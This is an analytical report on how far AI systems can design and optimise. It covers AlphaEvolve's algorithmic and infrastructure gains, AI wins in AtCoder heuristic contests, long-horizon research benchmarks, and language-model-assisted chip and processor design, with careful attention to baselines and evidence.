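A single multiplication yields the sum of two products that the answer needs, plus two unwanted terms, a₁a₂ and b₁b₂. Each unwanted term depends on only one matrix, so the program can calculate it once and reuse it across a whole row or column. But one of the needed products comes out as b₂a₂ instead of a₂b₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers but generally not when the a's and b's are blocks, so the trick fails on large matrices cut into blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. AlphaEvolve's method is therefore an advance for repeated use on blocks, but it doesn't use the fewest multiplications for one pair of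 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers.

The result may not have been the first even in its own setting. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, mention that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in 2024. They also improved AlphaEvolve's method by mathematically converting it into an equivalent one with rational coefficients, which works in every number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0.

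Multiplications are only part of the work. The first rational version needed 315 additions and other simple operations alongside its 48 multiplications. By October 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) had reduced this to 204, compared with 156 for the best version of Strassen's method, which uses 49 multiplications. If all operations count equally, the paper's formulas imply that the new method does less work than Strassen's only when the matrices have more than about 24 million rows. Variants that first convert the matrices into another form lower this threshold to several thousand rows, not counting the work of conversion. The 48-multiplication method therefore still has little practical value. Nobody appears to have reached 47 multiplications with complex numbers, which Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4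 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets as an open problem.

### Google's computers and open problems in mathematics

The results inside Google are less famous but more useful. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines across its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs even if half its processor is idle, so bad assignments waste capacity. AlphaEvolve evolved the formula that ranks the available machines for each job. If c is the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take and m the fraction of its free memory, the new formula is

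score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

If a job would take half of a machine's free processor capacity and half of its free memory, the machine scores −3. If it would take 80% of the free processor capacity and 20% of the free memory, the machine scores −5.25, because the job would leave a lot of memory but little processor capacity. The formula thus favours machines on which the job would take similar shares of both.

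The evaluator was a simulator that used past workloads. Novikov and colleagues checked the formula on recent workloads that the search had not seen, then deployed it everywhere. It recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise go to waste. This is strong evidence because the gain was measured after deployment, not only by the evaluator that guided the search.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a low-level program for an AI chip, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. It evolved the rule for dividing the matrices into pieces that suit the chip. Half of the matrix sizes used in practice were for optimizing the rule, and the other half were for testing it. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had written, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues report that this took days instead of several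 months of engineering, whereas Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) puts the human effort at weeks. The evidence for the speedup is therefore fairly solid, but the amount of engineering time saved is only roughly known.

In another result, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for attention, the central calculation in most language models, by 32%. It edited code that a compiler had generated, which engineers don't normally touch, so the speed-up was more an improvement on the compiler's work than on any engineer's. Human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for all inputs. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

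Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open math problems of finding the best object of some kind, such as the densest packing of shapes. It matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the matched results may already be optimal. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres so that all of them touch a central one, beating the previous record of 592. Some of the other gains were tiny, such as lowering a bound on a problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

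For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve again evolved search programs. Each program had a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. Early programs tended to make large gains from a poor start, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the problems behind the new results and advised on how to formulate them.

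### Which parts matter

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on matrix multiplication and the touching-spheres problem, removing or restricting one part of the system at a time. In one version, the model always received the starting program instead of earlier successes. Others removed the prompt's background information, the evolving instructions or the larger model, or allowed changes to only one function. Every version produced clearly worse results than the full system. This suggests that neither the language model nor the evolutionary search would have done nearly as well alone.

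Model quality seems to have become more important over time. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, whereas AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger ones and needs thousands of outputs instead of millions. All the 2025 results came from models that are now far behind the best, so those results probably understate what the method can do.

The method doesn't depend on Google's own models either. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among the open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems and performed well with models anyone can download. It also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 with equal budgets. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is weaker because it relies on published figures rather than a new run under the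 same conditions.

### Use outside the laboratory

Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and to everyone on its cloud service in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The system also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. On a power-grid problem, it helped raise the share of cases in which a model finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. Kohli and Vahdat say in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* that the benefit to grids has appeared only in simulations.

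*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes gains that customers report on code their staff had already worked on. The warehouse operator FM Logistic reports routes 10.4% better than those of an already highly optimised system. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after AlphaEvolve had tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. The marketing company WPP had gained about 1% in accuracy from manual work and gained 5–10% with AlphaEvolve.

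The seller chose these success stories, and there is no published count of the projects that failed. Some are also hard to interpret. A laboratory at Old Dominion University reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s model of human mortality with no prior knowledge of the literature. But AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, whose training data very likely included descriptions of that model, so this may have been recall. Still, many organisations have now improved their own mature software in this way, so the early results are unlikely to have depended on some peculiarity of Google's systems.

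### What the system invented and what people supplied

The division of labour is fairly consistent across these cases:

| Task | People supplied | AlphaEvolve invented |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 matrices | A way to treat the problem as a search for coefficients, a standard search program, a count of multiplications | A much better search program, which found the 48-multiplication method |
| Google's job scheduling | A model of scheduling as a packing problem, a simulator, past workloads, the existing formula | A new four-term formula |
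| Gemini's matrix kernel | A correct kernel, realistic matrix sizes, timings on real chips, the existing rule | A new rule for cutting up the matrices |
| Sales forecasts at the retailer Coolblue | The existing forecasting program, a score that covers both 7 and 28 days and penalises low forecasts heavily | New input features, a new mixture of models |

An evaluator can contain a lot of judgement. For the Coolblue score, someone had to decide that running out of stock is worse than having too much, that the first week should be considered separately, and how heavily to weight each. AlphaEvolve then searched for programs that scored well.

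Writing an evaluator can take a long time. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that it set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scores that would guide the system to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true if a first attempt takes hours and people need many attempts to learn what to ask for. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* warns that the system accepts neither a plain-language description nor code that doesn't yet work.

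A sceptic can therefore argue that AlphaEvolve is an optimiser and not a designer. On this view, the core of design is deciding what a thing should do, which constraints are real and how to tell a good version from a bad one, and people made these decisions before the search began. Novikov and colleagues describe a similar division of work, in which the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". They also say the system's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator.

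One reply is that much engineering has this form. An engineer who spends months tuning a kernel also starts with a correct kernel, a timer and a list of matrix sizes. The First Sea Lord gave the speed and range to the departments that worked on Simon's battleship. If this work counts as design when people do it, it should count when AlphaEvolve does it. The antenna algorithm chose from a set of listed options, but nobody had listed the changes that AlphaEvolve made to the matrix search program, and Klarna's engineers say it found rewrites that none of them would have tried.

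This reply seems right about what to call the work, and it shows that general-purpose models can be inventive designers within a fixed problem. But how much they design varies a lot. In the scheduling case, Google's engineers had reduced the problem to ranking machines that Borg had already approved, so no formula could send a job to a machine unable to run it. That left only one line of arithmetic to invent, far less than in the search for matrix methods.

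The reply also doesn't extend the result to abstract goals. Nobody has measured what share of engineering problems have a good evaluator, or could have one at a reasonable cost, and the published successes come from problems where somebody wrote one. The comparisons with people are also limited, because they compare AlphaEvolve's result with existing code, which may have been written by engineers with other things to do, rather than with a fresh attempt by engineers who had the same computing budget. Contests under common rules come closer to a fair test.

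An agent that wrote its own evaluator would do some of the work that people now do. Google already provides a tool that lets coding agents set up AlphaEvolve runs. An agent could in principle start from a sentence such as "pack our orders into fewer crates", write the first program and the evaluator, and run the search. The quality of the design would then depend partly on whether the agent's evaluator scored requirements that the sentence leaves out, such as keeping bleach away from food.

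## Optimisation tasks against expert programmers

In a heuristic programming contest, every entrant gets the same unfamiliar problem, the same number of hours and the same published scoring rule. The problem has a best answer, but no computer could find it in a reasonable time, so contestants write programs that search for good answers. AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs one of the best-known series and has let AI systems compete against people since 2025. Its contests provide the common rules that comparisons between AlphaEvolve and existing code lacked.

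### How a contest works

AtCoder's heuristic contests last from four hours to two weeks and attract around 1,000 programmers, including some who solve such problems for a living. Under the rules of the *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, contestants can submit as many programs as they like, at least five minutes apart, and see a provisional ranking. The organisers then run each contestant's last program on new inputs to decide the final ranking, so tuning a program to the provisional inputs gains little.

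One problem from 2021 gives the program 1,000 delivery orders and two seconds to pick 50 and plan a route. The route must start and end at a depot and collect each parcel before delivering it, and shorter routes score better. There are roughly 10^200 possibilities, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*.

An invented version with four orders shows the choices a contestant faces. The depot is on a long straight street, and the van must handle any two of these orders:

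| Order | Collect at | Deliver to |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 km west | 6 km west |
| B | 3 km west | 5 km west |
| C | 1 km east | 5 km east |
| D | 2 km east | 4 km east |

The contestant first needs a way to represent a solution. It could be a sequence of stops, such as "collect A, collect B, deliver B, deliver A", which the program changes by moving a stop or replacing one order with another. Or it could be just the set of chosen orders, with a fixed rule for working out the route. The sequence allows finer adjustments but leaves far more possibilities to search.

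Then the contestant needs a search method. The simplest is to start with any route and keep each change that shortens it. Suppose the program starts with A and B, which take 12 km. Swapping either one for C or D makes the route at least 18 km, because the van has to drive both ways. The program would stop at 12 km, even though C and D together take only 10 km.

Simulated annealing gets out of this trap by sometimes accepting a worse route. If a change adds d km, the program accepts it with probability

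exp(−d/T)

where T, called the temperature, starts high and gradually falls. Exchanging A for D adds 6 km. The program accepts this 37% of the time when T is 6, but only 0.25% of the time when T is 1. After that, exchanging B for C brings the route down to 10 km. The program thus tries very different plans early on and makes small repairs to one plan later.

A contestant could also add a bigger move that replaces both orders at once, which would go straight from 12 km to 10 km. The program can also try many more routes in its two seconds if it recalculates only the legs that change. The full problem has 100 stops, and moving one of them changes only three of the 101 legs.

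### From 21st place to first

AI systems went from good to unbeatable in these contests in about 14 months:

| Contest | Time allowed | AI entrant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic Contest 47, May 2025 | 4 hours | ALE-Agent | 21st of more than 1,000 |
| World finals, heuristic division, July 2025 | 10 hours | OpenAI model similar to o3 | 2nd, ahead of 11 of the 12 people |
| Heuristic Contest 58, December 2025 | 4 hours | ALE-Agent | 1st, ahead of 804 people |
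| World finals, heuristic division, July 2026 | 2 days | OpenAI system | 1st by a wide margin |
| World finals, algorithm division, July 2026 | 7 hours | OpenAI system | 1st, with all five problems solved |

The Japanese company Sakana AI first built ALE-Agent to accompany a benchmark of 40 past AtCoder problems, which Imajuku, Horie and colleagues describe in *ALE-Bench*. The agent's scaffold gives a general-purpose model written advice on standard techniques, including simulated annealing, and runs a search that keeps developing the most promising programs. People had therefore told the model which kinds of method tend to work in these contests, but not which would suit a particular problem.

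At the 2025 finals, Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked at OpenAI, beat the company's model by about 9.5%. The model had led for most of the ten hours, and Dębiak wrote afterwards that humanity had prevailed "for now". heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* gives the scores as about 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion, with identical hardware for everyone.

ALE-Agent's win that December was better than its usual results. Sakana AI puts the agent's rating across all its contests at 2592, which would rank 66th among active contestants. Each contest has only one problem, and some problems suit a given entrant much better than others.

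The organisers of the 2026 heuristic final chose a problem designed to help the human contestants, which makes the OpenAI model's result more impressive. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes Dębiak as saying that OpenAI "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

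The algorithm division is less relevant to design, because its problems have exact answers and a program either passes or fails, but it shows how quickly the models improved. OpenAI's models weren't good enough to enter it in 2025. A year later, OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300 and solved two problems that none of the 12 people solved. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), Borys Minaiev of OpenAI describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that lets it use more computing power. It had no internet access. The system is much closer to general-purpose AI than ALE-Agent is.

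### New ideas, faster tuning or more attempts

ALE-Agent's 21st place in 2025 owed a lot to how many attempts it could make. Sakana AI estimates that in four hours a person revises a program at most a dozen times, while a model can make about 100 revisions and ALE-Agent generated hundreds or thousands of candidates. During the contest, it climbed from 82nd to 21st by giving its simulated annealing more varied and efficient moves. It also found a quick statistical approximation to the score, which let it test more solutions. A strong human contestant would use these techniques too. ALE-Agent did worse in two-week contests and on problems poorly suited to simulated annealing, and it sometimes kept refining parts of a program that hardly affected the score.

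On ALE-Bench, Imajuku and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in different scaffolds. When the model kept revising its own program, it performed at about the level of the top 54% of contestants and cost $11 per problem. In ALE-Agent, it reached the top 7% and cost $100 per problem. Because ALE-Agent had both expert advice and extra spending, this comparison can't separate their effects.

Tom's Hardware reported that after the 2025 finals, Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests, praised Dębiak's unusual method and said the AI was excellent at raw optimisation but "fell short of human creativity". The December contest complicates this verdict. Contestants had to plan 500 steps of investment in machines that produce apples, machines that produce those machines, and so on. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because it seemed to need insight from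 careful experiments.

The expected solution was to compare many overall plans with a quick method and then refine the promising ones. ALE-Agent instead built an initial plan and improved it with simulated annealing that could rebuild large parts of the plan at once, for example by replacing both delivery orders. When building plans, it also valued machines that weren't yet running as if they were, which it called "virtual power". Iwata said that ALE-Agent had previously tended to stay within the approaches that problem authors expected and to do well by implementing them better, but this time it went beyond them.

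Sakana AI calls the result a novel algorithm, which seems a little strong, since the runner-up, a person who competes as yosupo, also used large moves. Nochide found no sign in the logs of the experimental insight he had expected to be necessary, and thought people were still better at building the initial plan. He credited the agent's win to an overwhelming amount of trial and error combined with reasoning. The agent chose an approach that the problem's author had not foreseen, but it probably recognised that the approach was good partly because it could try so many variants.

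ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro during those four hours, at a total cost of about $1,300. A programmer charging $150 an hour would cost $600 for the same time. The agent therefore won on equal time at perhaps twice the cost of one contestant's labour, although someone capable of winning such a contest might charge more. There is no comparable figure for OpenAI's entries. Dębiak guessed that people would need a few more days to reach the 2026 system's score, which suggests that its advantage was partly speed.

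### Tasks that take experts days

Contests of a few hours suit a system that can write programs quickly. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Seed research group at the Chinese company ByteDance, has 134 tasks that took experts 57.2 hours of work on average, and up to 320. Nineteen are optimisation problems like those AtCoder sets, and the rest cover software, science, formal mathematics, professional work and games. Agents can run their own tests freely and submit their work to a hidden judge, which returns a score or comments. Each run lasts 12 hours.

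Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after 12. Averaged over all the tasks, an agent's best score so far closely follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is the running time, S_max the level at which the score would stop rising, t_mid the time needed to reach half that level, and β the steepness of the rise. Scores from the first 6.5 hours were enough to predict the next 5.5 hours to within about one point. On single tasks, progress is much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

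Both leading models scored lowest on the optimisation tasks, with 36.5 for Opus 4.8 and 33.6 for GPT-5.5. These scores don't show that the models are worse than people at optimisation, because the 57.2 hours measure how much effort the tasks take, not what score an expert would reach in 12 hours. Scoring rules also differ between kinds of task.

*EdgeBench* directly tests whether agents merely benefit from more attempts. On 17 tasks, it compares one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points and the best of six averaged 36.1, so the agent was learning something during the long run that improved its later attempts.

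In one run, GPT-5.5 used raw data to reconstruct the published analysis of the first gravitational wave ever detected. Only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point, but together they raised it from 42.8 to 67.0. The judge scored each part of the analysis separately. When general improvements to the signal processing stopped helping, the agent used these scores to identify the motion of the two black holes as the weakest part, then spent an hour calibrating their masses. The score for that part rose from 64.2 to 89.0. This was a good decision about where to look, but it depended on having a separate score for each part.

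### The NanoGPT speed record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public challenge to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

METR also classified the ideas by origin. Techniques that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, techniques they substantially adapted made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented for the challenge made it another 1.6 times faster. The inventions include Muon, a way of updating a model's weights that developers have since used in much larger models. But the experts made most of their progress by choosing well among existing ideas, so an AI system that does the same isn't necessarily falling short of them.

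Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of these contributions as deep, but they looked similar to a random sample of recent human ones. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, an error people had missed for months. Specialist teams had built all four agents for machine-learning research or optimisation, and nobody disclosed how many failed attempts came before the successes. METR (2026) warned in July that such contributions are hard to measure against human effort because people mostly report successes.

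People's attempts also mostly fail. The Decoder reported METR's rough estimate that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that didn't help.

Prime Intellect avoided selective reporting in a larger experiment in August 2026 by publishing all its runs. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models worked on a related challenge that counts training steps instead of minutes. The models had no internet access and started at 3,290 steps. The best human result was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 closed 41% of this gap in the first day and 82% in 8.7 days, reaching 2,726 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. Prime Intellect ran most models at least three times and continued only the most promising run, so these figures are closer to each model's best performance than to its average.

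None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found the same useful ideas, but the better ones ran better experiments. Training results vary by chance, so a small improvement in one run may be luck. Weaker models often rejected an idea after a single bad result, and Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the design had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it started testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

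A large part of choosing an approach is deciding which ideas to test, how much evidence to collect and when to give up, because a designer rarely knows in advance that an idea will work. The best models seem to be good at all three on these tasks, although the human record was still better.

People still directed the work in METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script, and participants using Fable 5 progressed about 1.8 times as fast as those using Opus 4.6. This figure does not account for any difference in computing costs, and it does not show whether Fable 5 suggested better approaches or just carried out the participants' ideas more reliably.

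### When testing an idea is expensive

The strongest evidence against a general talent for choosing approaches comes from a task where the scoring was again fixed but a useful new idea was much harder to find. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training a model. The benchmark was a method from a recent paper that neither had seen. Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for its slower training. It seems to have done so by copying older methods.

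Yet a model comparable to GPT-5.6 had beaten the world's best contest programmers that July. One likely reason for the difference is how long a trial takes. A contestant's program runs in seconds, so an agent can write several quite different programs and keep whichever scores best. A training experiment takes far longer, so the agent has to choose which ideas to test before it has much evidence about them.

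The comparison was also a hard one for the agents, because Owen and Bye selected a paper that had succeeded, and most research projects don't produce a method that good. The agents must have had trouble carrying out the idea as well as choosing it, since newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match its results.

When the scoring rule is fixed and testing takes little time or money, general-purpose models can choose a representation and a search method well enough to beat the best human contestants. They usually choose from known techniques, as people mostly do, and sometimes combine them in ways that surprise experts. But entries are scored only on the final program, however many others the system discarded, so the results don't show how well it would choose if, like many engineers, it could build only one or two of its ideas.

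## Chip design and other hardware

A chip company can build only a few of its ideas. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* puts the usual development time for an advanced chip at 18 to 24 months, often longer. But the industry has spent decades writing software that predicts how a circuit will behave, so an agent can try many small changes before manufacturing. General-purpose models have begun to improve commercial chips this way, including circuits that experts had already optimised.

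### From circuit description to finished chip

The work goes through roughly six stages, with a lot of going back:

1. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning which units the chip will have, how much memory it needs and how data will move around.
2. They describe each unit in a language such as SystemVerilog. This description, called RTL (register-transfer level), sets out which values the circuit stores and how it works out new ones at each tick of its clock.
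3. Synthesis software turns the RTL into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits for jobs such as combining two bits.
4. In physical design, engineers and software choose a place for every cell and memory block and route the wires between them.
5. After final checks, the company sends the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The first chips come back months later.
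6. Engineers switch the chips on and test them.

Engineers judge the result by power, performance and area, or PPA. Power is the electricity the circuit uses. Performance is usually its clock speed or the work it does per second. Area is the silicon it occupies, and a smaller chip is cheaper because more fit on each wafer. Improving one of the three usually worsens another. For example, a multiplier that finishes in one clock cycle instead of two normally needs more cells, which take up space and use power.

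Software can check much of a chip design before tape-out. Simulation runs the RTL on test inputs, and formal tools can often prove that a rewritten circuit gives the same outputs as the old one for every possible input. Engineers know the area almost exactly once the layout exists. They can only estimate power, top speed and the share of manufactured chips that will work until they have finished chips to measure.

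Simulating a large chip is also very slow, so companies use emulators, machines that imitate the chip's circuits in hardware. Synopsys (2026), which sells chip-design software, reports that the emulation models for AMD's MI455X graphics chip had up to 20 billion gates.

### Rewriting circuits that already work

In 2025, Novikov and colleagues gave Google's AlphaEvolve the RTL description of a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit from one of Google's AI chips and asked it to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing its behaviour. AlphaEvolve found a short rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. If a circuit adds two numbers that never exceed 100, for example, the sum fits in 8 bits, and a description that reserves 16 may waste cells. Google's designers confirmed that the rewrite was correct and put it into a forthcoming chip. But the synthesis software had independently found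 the same saving at the next stage, so the rewrite probably did little to improve the finished chip.

OpenAI has reported much larger savings on Jalapeño, its first chip, which runs trained models for users. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and the chip company Broadcom contributed specialist knowledge. The engineers started using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the design in early 2025. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026) reports that one redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less standard-cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two, and that a redesigned adder also saved about 15%, with no change in its delay. If the multiplier can keep up with the chip's clock, it improves both area and delay, which usually conflict.

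OpenAI estimates that the models' changes together reduced the standard-cell area of Jalapeño's vector unit by about 13% and its matrix unit by about 10%. The effect on the whole chip is smaller. If a unit occupied a fifth of the chip, shrinking it by 13% would make the chip 2.6% smaller. OpenAI says the savings let its team fit more computing power into the chip on schedule.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the models found improvements to components that people had already optimised, and that human designers would have needed weeks to identify them (Briefly, *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*). This is mainly a claim about speed, since it implies that people could have found the same improvements with enough time.

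Tests on finished chips confirmed the changes, according to 凤凰网. Outside testers Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that, on several open models, the chip beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. They credit the close joint design of hardware and software. Their result can't be divided between the engineers and the models that changed the design, because nobody would pay to build a second Jalapeño without those changes for comparison.

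The same difficulty applies to development time. OpenAI says its models sped up parts of a process that took nine months from design to tape-out, but it also credits close cooperation between the teams and Broadcom's experience. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring and put the start of design work in mid-2024, so the nine months probably began in early 2025. Both timelines are fast by industry standards.

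### What the 14% measures

AMD's graphics chips were a harder test, because AMD has refined such designs for many years. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which describes work on key blocks of AMD's flagship graphics chip. The models read the RTL and proposed changes to the arithmetic, control logic and data movement. Synopsys's software then checked that each new version still did the same job and estimated its power, performance and area.

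The best result was a 14% improvement in PPA (power, performance and area). On blocks from AMD's next flagship processor, the gains were in single digits. OpenAI says the work took less than five months, compared with about a year normally. AMD has put some of the changes into chips it recently sent for manufacture and others into the design files for later versions.

The 14% is a maximum, so most blocks presumably improved by less. It is also not obvious what improved by 14%, because PPA is three quantities and 凤凰网 reports a single figure. Suppose engineers multiply power by area and divide by performance. A block that is 5% better on all three then scores 14% better overall:

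0.95 × 0.95 / 1.05 ≈ 0.86

A block that is 14% smaller, with the same power use and speed, gets the same score. Either result would be good on a mature design, but the difference would matter to a customer concerned about electricity bills.

In the terms used earlier, this was a scored goal with a strict specification. People supplied a working circuit and the checking software, chose the blocks, and decided what to accept. The starting circuits may have been better than human work alone, since AMD was reporting PPA gains in 2024 from Synopsys's specialised AI tools, which use reinforcement learning to tune designs. If these blocks had been through those tools, the general-purpose models found savings that the specialised tools had missed.

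Nobody has published measurements of the new circuits in finished AMD chips, and the chips containing them only recently went to manufacturing. The gains apply to particular blocks, and 凤凰网 warns that a whole graphics chip may not improve by as much. OpenAI and Synopsys are now training a model called GPT-Synopsys to operate chip-design software as a professional engineer would.

The comparison with a year of normal progress is the weakest part because, like the AlphaEvolve comparisons, it doesn't include a team with the same time and computing power as the models.

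### The dispute over AlphaChip

The dispute over Google's AlphaChip has shown how hard it is to choose a fair baseline in this field. AlphaChip is specialised, so it is not direct evidence about general-purpose models. It places a chip's large memory blocks one at a time, and Google trained it with reinforcement learning to keep the wires short and avoid crowding. In *Nature* in 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that equalled or beat those of Google's engineers on all the key measures.

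Outsiders could not check this because the chip designs were confidential. The published comparison also used Google's own engineers and an academic placement program and left out the leading commercial tools.

In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego tested Google's released code on public designs. Commercial software and human experts outperformed it, and simulated annealing, the decades-old search method that AtCoder contestants use, did so in most cases. The researchers also found that the code started from positions calculated by a commercial tool, which the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. Kahng withdrew a favourable commentary he had written for *Nature*. Igor Markov, another chip-design researcher, published a broader critique that reached similar conclusions.

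Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had handicapped AlphaChip by skipping the pre-training on earlier chips that it is supposed to learn from, using a twentieth as many of the processes that gather experience, and stopping training too early. The public designs also used much older manufacturing technology than Google's chips. Goldie and colleagues said that removing the initial positions made no difference, and noted that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its AI chips.

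*Nature* investigated, published an addendum in 2024 and let the paper stand. In 2025 the San Diego group published an updated assessment that used more modern designs and a stronger version of simulated annealing, and it still favoured the older methods. Neither side had persuaded the other by then. To settle the dispute, a test would need to use Google's confidential blocks and have a team of specialists tune each method on equal computing budgets.

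The critics' experiment was probably unfair to AlphaChip in some respects, but the original claim needed a comparison with stronger competitors. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, though it doesn't show that a well-tuned commercial tool would have done worse.

AMD's use of OpenAI's circuits has the same limitation. AMD is also OpenAI's business partner and so not a neutral judge, although it is unlikely to put a worse circuit into an expensive chip just to help a partner. The circuits are very likely better than the ones they replaced, but it is still unknown whether AMD's engineers could have matched them with the same resources.

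### Designing a whole processor

Rewriting a circuit does not change the chip's architecture. OpenAI also tested five models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. One task was to increase the throughput (work done in a given time) of the existing RTL. The other was to write a processor from a written specification. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs in total.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on the first task for both processors when each run used about 112,000 tokens. Its average on PicoRV32 was about twice GPT-6 Astra's. All five models scored higher when they wrote a new processor, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged over 0.7 for PicoRV32 and about 0.75 for Ibex on a normalised scale.

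OpenAI cautions against concluding that models design better when given more freedom. A new processor could leave out features such as performance counters and some of the extra instructions, so the models had less to build. OpenAI also wants future tests to limit the area and to check timing after physical synthesis. 凤凰网 gives no engineer's score on either task, so the results show progress between models but don't show that models outperform people.

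*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes a University of Tokyo project in which agents developed a very simple processor into one that works on up to three instructions at once and can execute them out of order. A person set the goal for each stage, suggested directions such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design, wrote the RTL, tested it and diagnosed problems. The records for three late changes include only 11 messages from the person to the coordinating agent.

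The final design scored 5.61 per megahertz on CoreMark, a standard processor benchmark, up from 1.36 at the start. Itoh and Kadomoto compare it with two human-designed open-source processors. All three run on FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. Each processor's total score is its score per megahertz multiplied by its clock speed.

| Processor | Score per MHz | Clock speed | Total score | Logic elements |
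|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' final design | 5.61 | 130 MHz | About 730 | 30,344 |
| NaxRiscv | 5.02 | 155 MHz | About 780 | About 13,300 |
| VexRiscv | 2.57 | 200 MHz | About 510 | 1,935 |

The agents' processor has the highest score per megahertz. NaxRiscv does slightly more work per second than the agents' design with less than half the logic, and VexRiscv does 70% as much with about a sixteenth of the logic. The comparison is rough, because the two older processors ran on a faster grade of FPGA and the compiler settings differed, but clearly no processor in the table is best on every measure. Someone building a cheap sensor would probably choose VexRiscv, which the agents could not have known from a benchmark score.

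### When a quick test misleads

The Tokyo project also measured how slow hardware tests can be. The full benchmark runs for 11 seconds on the real board, but simulating it took 3.9 hours, even for this small processor. Putting the design on an FPGA and running the benchmark took 24.5 minutes, most of it spent preparing the FPGA.

Designers therefore rely on short tests, and one of these was misleading. The agents had changed how the processor predicts which instructions will come next. The new version needed fewer clock cycles than the old one in a test of 10 iterations, but 10% more over the full 8,000. It was 2.6% more efficient until iteration 237, then suddenly became slower and stayed that way.

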